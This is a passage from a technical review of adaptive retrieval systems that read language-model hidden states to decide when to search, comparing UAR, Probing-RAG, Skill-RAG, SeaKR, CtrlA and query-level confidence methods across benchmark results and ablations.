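A stricter threshold designed for several tasks accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but it accepted only 24% of correct ones, compared with 52% for the default threshold. A system that searched whenever the probe did not accept an answer would therefore search for 76% of the questions the model had already answered correctly, which removes most of the benefit of using a probe.

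Labelled questions from the new domain are the better remedy. A modest number can show whether the probe still ranks questions well there. If so, the same labels can help reset the threshold. Otherwise, the system needs a new probe. That may not take much more labelling, since about 160 questions were enough to find a robust direction for trivia, although simple sums needed more data than the other question sets.

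## Retrieval systems that act on hidden states

After a probe predicts that a model needs retrieval, the system must still write a search query, choose passages and produce a new answer, and each step affects its final accuracy. Four systems from 2024 use hidden states at different points in this process, and a fifth, from April 2026, extends one of them. Their developers used models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. The results below are the developers' own, although Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues (2025) independently tested adaptive retrieval methods in *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?*.

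### Four classifiers in a fixed order

The probe that Cheng and colleagues place on the last token of the input is one part of a system called UAR (Unified Active Retrieval). Knowing a fact doesn't settle whether to search for it. Some users want a poem, others want to see a source, and a model may confidently name a chief executive who has since left. UAR therefore applies four classifiers to the same hidden state, each a single layer with two outputs, and goes through them in order:

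1. Has the user asked for a search? If so, retrieve.
2. Does the request need factual knowledge? If not, answer directly.
3. Does the answer change over time? If so, retrieve.
4. Does the model know the answer? If not, retrieve. Otherwise, answer directly.

The question "Who is the CEO of Google?" should therefore trigger a search at the third step, whatever the fourth classifier would have predicted. UAR places retrieved passages after the question, so the model can reuse the hidden states it has already computed for the question.

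Each classifier has its own training data. For the first, a language model expanded ten handwritten search requests into 3,000, and the team added such requests to half of the training inputs. The second separates TriviaQA and TAQA questions from instructions that, according to GPT-4, need no facts. The third separates the TriviaQA questions from the TAQA questions, whose answers change over time. The fourth uses the strict TriviaQA labels, which require ten correct answers out of ten.

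Cheng and colleagues also built a benchmark, AR-Bench, with one test per classifier. Each test has 8,000 inputs, half of which need retrieval, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the Llama 2 chat models.

| Test | Relevant classifier alone, 7B | All four in order, 7B | All four in order, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search requested | 98.3 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| Factual | 99.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
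| Time-sensitive | 99.4 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| Known or unknown | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 |

UAR's accuracy averages 85.3% for the 7B model and 86.3% for the 13B model across the four tests. The first three tests, which concern the request rather than what the model has learned, raise that average a lot. On the known-or-unknown test, the 7B system scored 72.3%, just two points above a classifier that uses only the question's text.

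The fourth classifier also seems to lower the other three scores, because an input that doesn't request a search may still reach the fourth step, where a mistake can trigger a needless search. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the fourth classifier is the system's bottleneck. To improve it, they fine-tuned the whole language model as a classifier, but accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 75.7% for the 7B model and from 73.5% to 76.3% for the 13B model. The strict labels may partly explain the limited accuracy, since chance decides the label of many questions that the model usually gets right.

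The other classifiers' near-perfect scores are probably due partly to the training data. The time-sensitive questions come from one dataset and the stable ones from another, so a classifier could learn to tell the datasets apart by their style. The 7B system retrieved for 99.7% of TAQA questions but only 78.5% of questions in FreshQA, a set about current facts that was absent from training. Some FreshQA questions have stable answers, so not every skipped search was a mistake. But some were, because UAR's accuracy on FreshQA was 59.7%, compared with 65.4% for searching every time.

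### Probing a draft answer

UAR makes its decision before the model has written anything. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing-RAG*, let the model write first and then probe the draft:

1. The model writes a short rationale and an answer without any documents.
2. At each of several layers, the system averages the hidden states over all the tokens of the rationale and answer, then normalises the average.
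3. A separate probe for each layer converts this average into two numbers (logits), one in favour of retrieving and one in favour of stopping.
4. The system adds up each kind of logit across the layers and compares the totals.
5. If retrieving wins, the system searches with the question and the draft together, and the model writes a new rationale and answer using five passages. The process then returns to step 2, until the probes favour stopping or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

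In symbols, with r for a layer's retrieve logit and s for its stop logit, the system searches if

Σ r + θ > Σ s

where θ is an adjustable threshold. Suppose three layers give retrieve logits of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9, and stop logits of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3. The totals are 1.1 and 0.8, so with θ = 0 the system searches, even though two of the three layers favour stopping. With θ = −0.5 it would stop.

Gemma-2B has 18 layers, and the probes read layers 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Each probe is nonlinear, with its own hidden layer. Together the probes are about 5 MB, roughly 1/2,000 the size of the separate classifier in Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions by complexity. The draft adds more overhead than the probes, because the model has to write a full rationale before the system can decide whether to retrieve.

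The training questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model answered each one twice, once without retrieval and once with retrieved passages, and the label recorded whether the answer was correct. After balancing right and wrong answers, the team had 26,060 training examples. Including answers written with passages makes sense because the probes have to evaluate such answers from the second round on. But the label doesn't show whether another search would help. If the passages already contain the answer and the model has misread them, the probes should still trigger another retrieval.

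Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RAG*, address the question of what to do after a failed search. Their system probes the closed-book answer, runs an ordinary search if the probes predict failure, and then probes the new answer. If the probes still predict failure, a prompt asks the language model to diagnose the problem and choose one of four strategies:

- rewrite the query in words closer to those the documents use;
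- split the question into smaller ones;
- search for a specific missing piece of evidence;
- give up, because further searches are unlikely to help.

One example is the question "When does the new My Hero Academia movie come out?", for which the dataset gives 5 July 2018, the date of the Japanese premiere. The first search found only the American release in September. Probing-RAG then added the earlier context to its query, and the second search returned results about a Japanese rock band. Skill-RAG rewrote the query to ask for the film's Japanese release date, using its title, and found the answer. A question about a "new" film is also time-sensitive, so UAR's third classifier should trigger a search whether or not the model remembers a date.

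Skill-RAG uses its probes only to decide whether the model needs help. A prompted model then chooses the strategy from the text of the question, the failed answer and the evidence. Wei and colleagues say that neither decision needs extra model calls, which is hard to reconcile with prompting a model to choose the strategy.

Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that hidden states could guide the choice of strategy. They plotted the hidden states for questions the system still answered incorrectly after three rounds of search. The two-dimensional plot showed two clusters, which they interpret as bad queries and hopeless cases. The first cluster shrank when the system applied its four strategies. The clusters merged when they replaced those strategies with more than six that a language model had proposed. Such a plot can exaggerate or hide separation, so training a probe to predict which strategy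 will work would be a better test.

### Measuring disagreement among hidden states

Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SEAKR*, do without a trained probe. Their system, SeaKR, samples several continuations of the same prompt and measures how much their hidden states differ. It works through a complex question one reasoning step at a time:

1. Given the question and the reasoning so far, the model samples 20 continuations.
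2. The system takes the hidden state of the token that ends each continuation, at the middle layer (16 of 32 in the 7B Llama 2 chat model).
3. It computes an uncertainty score from the 20 hidden states and searches if the score is above a threshold.
4. The search query is a draft of the next reasoning step with its low-probability tokens removed, as in FLARE.
5. For each of the top three passages, the model samples continuations again with that passage in the prompt. The system keeps the passage that gives the lowest uncertainty.
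6. At the end, the model answers in two ways, once from its reasoning steps and once from the collected passages, and the system keeps the answer with the lower uncertainty.

The score comes from *INSIDE* (2024), a method for detecting hallucinations. With the notation of *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), and an average over the k samples, it is

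G = ZᵀJZ

U = (1/k) log det(G + αI)

The columns of Z are the k hidden states, and J centres each one by subtracting the average of its entries. Each entry of the Gram matrix G is the dot product of two centred hidden states. The determinant of G, det G, is small when the hidden states point in nearly the same direction and large when they spread out. For two hidden states, it is the square of the area of the parallelogram they span. If the two are identical, this area is 0, which has no logarithm, so the method adds a small number α to the diagonal of G. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection, uses α = 0.001 in its implementation.

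Take two samples with the hidden states (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The entries of each average to 0, so J changes nothing. Each has length 1 and their dot product is 0, so G is the identity matrix. With α = 0.001 the determinant is 1.001², and U is about 0. If both samples had the first hidden state instead, every entry of G would be 1. For two centred hidden states of length 1 with dot product c, the determinant is (1 + α)² − c², which gives these values (with natural logarithms):

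| Dot product of the two hidden states | det(G + αI) | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (identical) | 0.0020 | −3.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.1920 | −0.83 |
| 0.0 (at right angles) | 1.0020 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of −1, a system would search in the second and third cases but not the first. The scale depends on α, on the number of samples and on the length of the hidden states, so a threshold for one model may not suit another. Yao and colleagues chose a threshold of −6 based on a sample of Natural Questions and used it for every dataset.

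Comparing hidden states should reduce the effect of wording, since "Canada" and "He was born in Canada" give the same answer but share few tokens. It probably doesn't remove the effect, because the two phrasings still differ in length and form.

In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the question is whether the film director Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. The model's draft gave Jodorowsky's date of birth as 7 July 1929. The model's uncertainty score was −4.4, above the threshold of −6, so SeaKR searched. With the first passage from the search engine, which didn't contain the date, the score was −4.37. The second and third passages both gave the correct date, 17 February 1929, and scored −4.91 and −4.88, so SeaKR kept the second, which had the lowest uncertainty. But −4.91 is still well above the threshold, so the model counts as uncertain even after reading the right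 passage. In this case the score was more useful for comparing passages than as an absolute measure.

A reasoning step with a search takes 20 sampled continuations for the decision and 60 for the three passages. With another 40 for the final choice, a question with two such steps could need 200. Yao and colleagues report that 20 parallel samples take about as long as one, but the samples still use computing capacity that a busy server may need for other users.

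### Steering one direction and monitoring another

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *CTRLA* to treating disagreement among a model's answers as a sign that it doesn't know the answer. A model that replies "I don't know" every time is consistent but still needs retrieval, while one that phrases a known answer in several ways may look uncertain. Their system, CtrlA, looks for directions in the hidden states that correspond to honesty and confidence.

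To find the honesty direction, they put the same statement after two instructions, one asking the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other a dishonest person. Any difference between the hidden states of the statement's tokens therefore comes from the instruction. They computed this difference for every token of many statements and took the first principal component at each layer, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. They found the confidence direction the same way, using "confident" and "unconfident" instead, with statements that GPT-4 wrote. About 512 statements were enough to find a useful direction.

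CtrlA uses the two directions differently. It steers with the honesty direction, adding a multiple of it to every token's hidden state at each layer during generation:

h′ = h + λ · v_honesty, with λ = 0.3

It monitors the confidence direction by taking its dot product with each token's hidden state, averaging over the layers and rescaling the result against the earlier tokens:

score = scaled average over layers of (h · v_confidence) − τ, with τ = 0

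The system checks only content words that have not appeared before. If any of them has a negative score, the system searches and the model rewrites that segment of its answer. The query can be the question plus the draft with its low-confidence words removed, or one that the model writes to check the draft.

The confidence monitor is a linear score, like the probes that predict correctness, but its training data contrast a confident persona with an unconfident one instead of correct answers with incorrect ones. The method therefore needs no graded answers, but the direction could capture a style of speaking as well as the model's certainty about a fact.

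### End-to-end results

UAR was slightly more accurate than constant retrieval and searched much less on some datasets. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy in per cent. The questions in DROP are about a supplied passage and, like those in GSM8K, need no outside facts.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search | UAR | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 49.7% |
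| GSM8K | 26.9 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 0.1% |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 50.1% |
| WebQuestions | 59.8 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 25.0% |
| TAQA | 16.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 99.7% |
| FreshQA | 35.6 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 78.5% |
| Average | 43.1 | 49.2 | 50.5 | |

An operator who knew each question's dataset in advance could beat UAR by always searching on TriviaQA, TAQA and FreshQA and never on the other three, which would average 52.2%. That is a demanding comparison, because UAR doesn't know the dataset, but most of its shortfall comes from two kinds of question that it seemed to have almost solved on AR-Bench. It searched for half of the DROP questions, which need no search, and didn't search for a fifth of the FreshQA questions. With the 13B model, UAR searched for only 3.7% of DROP questions and averaged 53.3%, compared with 52.1% for constant retrieval.

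Baek and colleagues tested Probing-RAG on 500 questions from each of five datasets. The probes were not trained on MuSiQue or 2WikiMultihopQA, which both require combining several facts. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Gemma-2B, no search | Gemma-2B, one search | Gemma-2B, Probing-RAG | Mistral-7B, no search | Mistral-7B, one search | Mistral-7B, Probing-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
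| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 |
| Natural Questions | 24.6 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 19.8 | 35.0 | 39.4 |
| TriviaQA | 45.4 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| MuSiQue | 4.8 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.0 | 38.4 | 43.6 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| Average | 29.2 | 27.4 | 35.8 | 24.4 | 32.4 | 34.7 |

The large gains are on datasets the probes were trained on. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Gemma-2B with Probing-RAG answered only three more questions correctly than Gemma-2B alone. On each of the two datasets the probes were not trained on, Mistral-7B answered four more questions correctly with Probing-RAG than with a single search. Without retrieval, Mistral scored lower than the much smaller Gemma, which suggests that the prompt or the grading suited Gemma better.

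The comparison also depends on the metric. When the reference answer is "Royal Canadian", "Royal Canadian Air Force" counts as correct under "accuracy" as used here, but not under exact match. By exact match, Gemma-2B with Probing-RAG averaged 22.8%, close to the 22.4% of DRAGIN, which uses token probabilities and attention weights to decide when to search. But DRAGIN ran 13,570 searches for the 2,500 questions, while Probing-RAG ran 1,988, about a fifth fewer than one search per question. Probing-RAG answered 57% of questions without searching and searched more than once for 22%.

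Wei and colleagues ran Probing-RAG on a newer and larger model, Gemma2-9B, alongside their own system. The in-domain row is the average over HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Test set | No search | One search | Probing-RAG | Skill-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain average | 48.5 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| MuSiQue | 9.8 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 20.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.5 | 43.8 | 38.9 | 52.5 |
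| Average of all five | 40.0 | 41.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |

On the out-of-domain datasets, Probing-RAG did worse than a single search, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it did 5.6 points worse than no search at all. These results come from a competing team's run of the system on 500 questions per new dataset, but they are consistent with the transfer problems that probes show elsewhere. Skill-RAG's lead also depends on the metric, since DRAGIN had a higher average exact match score (32.7% vs. 31.0%).

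SeaKR and CtrlA both report F1 scores for the 7B Llama 2 chat model on questions that require combining several facts. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| Search at every reasoning step | 26.5 | 30.4 |
| DRAGIN | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| SeaKR | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| CtrlA | 40.8 | 42.4 |

Liu and colleagues took SeaKR's figures from its paper rather than rerunning it, so small differences in set-up could account for some of the gap. SeaKR's advantage was less consistent on single-fact questions. It scored 36.5 on SQuAD, compared with 28.7 for DRAGIN, but on Natural Questions it was slightly behind FLARE (35.5 to 35.9) and well behind Self-RAG (40.2), whose developers had fine-tuned it on data modelled on Natural Questions.

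With Mistral-7B, CtrlA reached 76.4% on TriviaQA and 61.8% on PopQA, compared with 62.7% and 51.9% for a single search. It doesn't reduce searches much. It averaged 3.28 searches per question on HotpotQA, slightly more than DRAGIN's 3.02, and 2.01 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with DRAGIN's 2.84. CtrlA is therefore better understood as a way to make a model check its answers than to avoid retrieval.

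### How much the hidden-state signal contributes

UAR allows the cleanest estimate because it searches at most once and uses the same answer prompts as the baselines. Its accuracy can be compared with that of a system that searches for the same share of questions but picks them at random. On TriviaQA, random choice at UAR's rate would give an expected accuracy of 62.15 + 0.501 × (68.73 − 62.15), or about 65.4%. The next table repeats this calculation for the two datasets that mainly test whether the model knows a stable fact.

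| Model and dataset | Share searched | Random choice at that rate | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 50.1% | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| 7B, WebQuestions | 25.0% | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 48.5% | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| 13B, WebQuestions | 31.2% | 56.5 | 59.2 |

Choosing by hidden state therefore scores about two to five points higher than choosing at random, and the gain extends to WebQuestions, which was not in the classifiers' training data. By the same calculation, the text-only classifier's 65.4% on TriviaQA with the 7B model matches what random choice would score at the same search rate. UAR beats the better of the two fixed policies by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, so on these datasets the signal mostly reduces the number of searches.

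Choosing when to search can't explain all of Probing-RAG's improvement. Baek and colleagues found that, of the HotpotQA questions Gemma-2B could answer without retrieval, it still answered 73.8% correctly after a single search. If that rate holds for the test questions, about 20.7% of them are answered correctly both with and without a search, and a further 7.5% only with one. Choosing perfectly between no search and a single search would then score about 35.5%. Probing-RAG scored 39.4%, so some of its gain must come from the later rounds or from including the draft in the query. The same estimate gives a ceiling of about 32% on Natural Questions and 47% on TriviaQA, and Probing-RAG exceeded both.

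Its published ablations vary the probes but don't replace them with another signal. Raising θ from −2 to 2, which makes the system search more, increased average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.2%, although accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell by three points. Using five layers instead of only layer 6 raised the average from 35.2% to 35.5%. Training on 1,000 examples instead of 26,060 lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, so adapting the probes to a new domain may not require labeling many questions. Across such variants, probe accuracy and system accuracy had a correlation of 0.93. Better probes seem to give better answers, but the variants also differ in how often they search. A fairer test of the hidden states would keep the same loop and queries but use token-level confidence instead of the probes to decide when to stop.

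Skill-RAG's gain over Probing-RAG, by contrast, probably comes mainly from prompting and query rewriting. Both systems probe a draft to decide whether to continue, and they differ mainly in what they do after a failure. Skill-RAG's new strategies added at most 1.4 points on the in-domain sets but 6.1 on MuSiQue and 13.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. This comparison doesn't show how much the probes contribute to Skill-RAG, since its router might do as well with a simpler failure signal.

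Yao and colleagues replaced SeaKR's hidden-state signal and kept the rest of the system. They ran this test on 500 questions from each dataset, so the full system's scores differ slightly from those above. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version of SeaKR | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Entropy of the output tokens as the uncertainty score | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
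| Perplexity of the draft as the score | 35.2 | 36.9 | 33.4 |
| Asking the model whether it knows enough | 33.9 | 37.3 | 34.2 |
| Search at every step | 35.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Search engine's first passage, without re-ranking | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.0 |

Hidden states beat the best output-based score by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The advantage is consistent but small, and with 500 questions the difference on HotpotQA could easily be noise. Deciding when to search improved SeaKR's results by 2.1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by half a point or less on the other two datasets. Re-ranking, which uses the same uncertainty score, added more on all three, between 1.1 and 2.8 points. So the hidden states helped SeaKR more in choosing what to read than in choosing when to search. Choosing between two ways of producing the final answer added about 0.8 points over using the better one alone.

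CtrlA's ablations compare honesty steering with an ordinary prompt to be honest. Accuracy on PopQA was 58.5% without steering, 60.2% with the prompt and 61.8% with steering. On 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 was 41.5 without steering, 41.0 with the prompt and 43.7 with steering. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, steering raised the share of reference answers found only from 36.8% to 37.0%. Steering therefore improved on the prompt on at least two of the three sets. In separate tests without retrieval, steering worked best at the middle layers.

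Search quality mattered more. On ASQA, replacing a retriever that compares meanings with one that matches keywords lowered the score from 37.0% to 28.5%. With the better retriever, scores ranged from 32.8% to 37.0% depending on the choice of query. On PopQA, CtrlA scored 43.7% with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 61.8% when it could also search the web. The single-search baseline also had web access, so its 51.9% is a fair comparison. Steering explains about a third of CtrlA's ten-point lead, and the rest could come from the confidence monitor, the rewritten queries or the chance to revise each segment.

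None of the main ablations replaces the confidence monitor with another trigger. Liu and colleagues tested the monitor directly on 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and it classified 47 and 42 of them correctly. That is a good result, but detecting unanswerable questions is a different task from predicting when the model needs retrieval. A question nobody can answer may be easy to recognise from its wording, while "In which country was Michael J. Fox born?" looks much like a question the model can answer. A search would also probably help with the Fox question, but not with one nobody can answer.

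## Comparisons with stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated sampling

Hidden states predict errors better than stated confidence in most studies that test both. They usually do about as well as, or somewhat worse than, the probabilities of an answer's tokens or agreement among sampled answers. Their main advantage over those two signals is that they take less computation, because a system can read them before the model writes anything. On questions that combine several facts, the one complete hidden-state system in the largest comparison was neither more accurate nor less computationally demanding.

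### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is a weak competitor because it depends on how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those same questions when given the choice to answer or pass.

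*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects whether it will stand by its answer. The part of stated confidence not shared with calibrated token probabilities predicted whether the model would later abstain, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance.

Stated confidence is therefore a weak baseline, and token probabilities also beat it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli in which linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. The paper adds that the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which takes a single pass, also does much better than stated confidence.

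Ghosh and colleagues compared all three kinds of signal on 842 factual and mathematical questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The models got 28% of the questions right, so always forecasting 28% would score 0.202. Stated confidence scored 0.171, a linear probe on the question 0.152, and agreement among ten sampled answers 0.147.

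Two features of the design affect how to read this ranking. The probe was trained to predict whether the ten samples would disagree, so it had little chance of beating sampling itself. The team also calibrated each signal separately for each combination of model and dataset, so every signal benefited from differences in difficulty between datasets, such as popular trivia and competition mathematics. Without this calibration, stated confidence might have scored much worse.

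### The comparison of 35 methods

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 uncertainty estimates with eight adaptive retrieval methods, using Llama 3.1 8B, one keyword-based search engine and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Their ten metrics cover answer quality, the number of calls to the model and the retriever, and self-knowledge, their term for how well a score predicts whether the closed-book answer is right. Each uncertainty estimate gives one number per question, which a small classifier trained on labelled questions uses to choose between the closed-book answer and a single search.

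The table shows four of the methods next to the two fixed policies. DRAGIN uses token probabilities and attention weights, and SeaKR measures disagreement among hidden states. The last two columns are simple uncertainty estimates. One measures how similar several sampled answers are in wording, and the other measures the average entropy of the answer's tokens. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, model calls per question and searches per question, in that order.

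| Dataset | Never search | Always search | DRAGIN | SeaKR | Answer similarity | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 49.6 / 1.0 / 1 | 48.0 / 4.5 / 2.24 | 40.6 / 14.6 / 1.00 | 51.2 / 1.6 / 0.58 | 49.8 / 1.9 / 0.88 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 31.2 / 1.0 / 1 | 29.8 / 4.3 / 2.14 | 26.8 / 14.6 / 1.00 | 31.8 / 2.0 / 0.96 | 31.4 / 2.0 / 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 61.0 / 1.0 / 1 | 66.6 / 4.1 / 2.06 | 65.6 / 14.6 / 1.00 | 64.6 / 1.2 / 0.22 | 65.0 / 1.3 / 0.30 |
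| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 / 1.0 / 0 | 37.4 / 1.0 / 1 | 45.6 / 5.8 / 2.92 | 39.8 / 12.3 / 2.44 | 37.6 / 2.0 / 0.97 | 37.8 / 1.9 / 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 41.0 / 1.0 / 1 | 43.0 / 5.1 / 2.56 | 42.4 / 9.9 / 1.76 | 41.0 / 2.0 / 0.95 | 41.0 / 2.0 / 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 10.0 / 1.0 / 1 | 13.4 / 6.3 / 3.15 | 11.8 / 12.3 / 2.40 | 10.0 / 2.0 / 1.00 | 10.0 / 2.0 / 1.00 |

On the first three datasets, whose questions need one fact each, the simple estimates match or beat the elaborate systems except on TriviaQA. On the other three, the systems that can search repeatedly do better than the simple estimates. Some of them need many model calls to do so. One version of Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models, made 80 calls per MuSiQue question.

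The two simple estimates search selectively on only two of the six datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On SQuAD and the three multi-fact sets, they search for at least 93% of questions, so their results are close to those of constant retrieval. On Natural Questions, answer similarity scored 51.2%, compared with an expected 47.5% from searching for a random 58% of questions. On TriviaQA, it scored 64.6%, compared with an expected 63.0% from searching for a random 22%. These gains are real but modest, and probably overstated, because the team tried five kinds of classifier for each estimate and reported the best.

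Three of the 27 estimates use hidden states, and all three are variants of the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state in a set of training examples and Σ is the covariance matrix of those states, which describes how their entries vary together. The distance is large when a hidden state is unusual compared with the training examples. For answer accuracy, the three variants had average ranks of 12.7, 13.5 and 15.0, among the four worst of the 27, while answer similarity had an average rank of 6.5. The hidden-state estimates triggered a search for at least 95% of the questions on five datasets and at most 8% on TriviaQA, so in effect they applied one policy per dataset.

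This is good evidence against distance measures but much weaker evidence about probes. Distance measures can fail because an unusual question can be easy and a familiar-looking one can require a fact the model lacks. A probe trained on right and wrong answers is fitted directly to the difference between them, but the comparison includes no such probe.

### Better predictions without better answers

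SeaKR provides the strongest support for using hidden states in this comparison. The next table gives each score's AUROC for predicting whether a closed-book answer is correct.

| Dataset | SeaKR | DRAGIN | Answer similarity | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
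| HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

SeaKR predicts best on all three single-fact datasets, although its lead on Natural Questions is only one point. Its answer accuracy on Natural Questions is the lowest in the comparison, four points below never searching. DRAGIN predicts little better than guessing, yet it has the highest answer accuracy on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. With results normalised within each dataset, the correlation between AUROC and answer accuracy was −0.02.

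One reason is the threshold. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the threshold from SeaKR's own paper, which used an older Llama model, and with it SeaKR searched for every single-fact question, so its good ranking there had no effect on when it searched. (The team tried other thresholds and found that this one gave the best results, so a better one may not exist for this pipeline.)

A second reason is that answers improve only if the search helps. If A₀ is closed-book accuracy, s the share of questions searched and B the average retrieval benefit on those questions, then a system that searches at most once has

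accuracy = A₀ + s · B

This formula does not include AUROC. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. With one score, the system runs a search for 45 of those questions, and with another, only 35. If the search finds nothing useful for the extra ten, the system corrects no more answers with the better score than with the worse one.

The rest of the pipeline also affects answer quality. DRAGIN writes better queries and searches more than twice per question, which can make up for poor timing. The 27 uncertainty estimates all share the same prompts and search engine, and their ranks for AUROC and accuracy had a correlation of 0.65. Better prediction therefore tends to produce better answers when the rest of the pipeline is the same. However, estimates that compare sampled answers led on accuracy, while estimates from token probabilities led on AUROC.

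The same problem affects the out-of-domain tests, in which the team trained each classifier on one dataset and applied it to the others. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its value, so an accuracy of 50% would stay above 48%. The classifiers' accuracy at predicting errors fell much more in the worst cases, and after a transfer they tended to search more often. Bad predictions can have little effect on answer accuracy when most questions need a search anyway. The plain Mahalanobis distance had the best average change in answer accuracy, a gain of 0.8%, but a transfer has little effect on a method that nearly always makes the same decision. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also conclude, from measures of how complicated each estimate's decision rule is, that hidden-state methods are harder to generalise. Their transfer results for answer accuracy don't show this, since another variant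 of the distance lost only 0.4%.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, read hidden states without training anything. Their prompt asks the model to respond only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately. From the final hidden state, the output head gives each word a logit, and the method compares the two:

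P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

The output head can also take hidden states from earlier layers and tokens, so each layer l and token n has its own P(Yes). The method, called Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of them:

IC = Σₙ Σₗ wₙ · vₗ · P(Yes | hₙ,ₗ)

The weights wₙ for tokens and vₗ for layers are each proportional to exp(−α·d²), where d is the distance from the last token or the last layer, and each set adds up to 1. With α = 1, as in the experiments, the last token and the last layer each get a weight of 0.72, the ones before them 0.27 and the third from last 0.01. About 97% of the total weight therefore falls on the four readings from the last two tokens at the last two layers.

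With only those four readings, for example, the two weights become 0.73 and 0.27. If the last token has a P(Yes) of 0.6 at the last layer and 0.7 at the layer before, its weighted average is 0.63. If the previous token has 0.5 and 0.4 at those layers, its weighted average is 0.47. Internal Confidence is then 0.73 × 0.63 + 0.27 × 0.47, or about 0.59.

Chen and colleagues tested Phi 3.8B, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and GSM8K, counting a question as answerable if the model's greedy answer was right. Internal Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.67 for the three models, respectively. A single P(Yes) from the last token and layer scored 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61, and an unweighted average over layers and tokens scored 0.57, 0.62 and 0.64. Five other baselines use only the improbability of the question's tokens, and the best of them scored 0.58, 0.59 and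 0.60. The last baseline, which measures the similarity of hidden states across layers, scored 0.48 for all three models, slightly worse than guessing. On GSM8K, the summed improbability of the tokens, which grows with the length of the question, did about as well as Internal Confidence for Llama and Qwen and much better for Phi.

The signal was weaker on harder factual questions. For Llama on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult questions, the AUROC was 0.56. On TruthfulQA, the middle layers gave the best readings, so the team used 100 labelled questions to find the centre of the weights, which meant the method was no longer training-free on that dataset.

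The trade-off is clearest in the comparison with methods that first generate an answer. The table gives AUROC and seconds per question for Qwen 14B.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.719 (0.2 s) | 0.626 (0.2 s) | 0.668 (0.3 s) |
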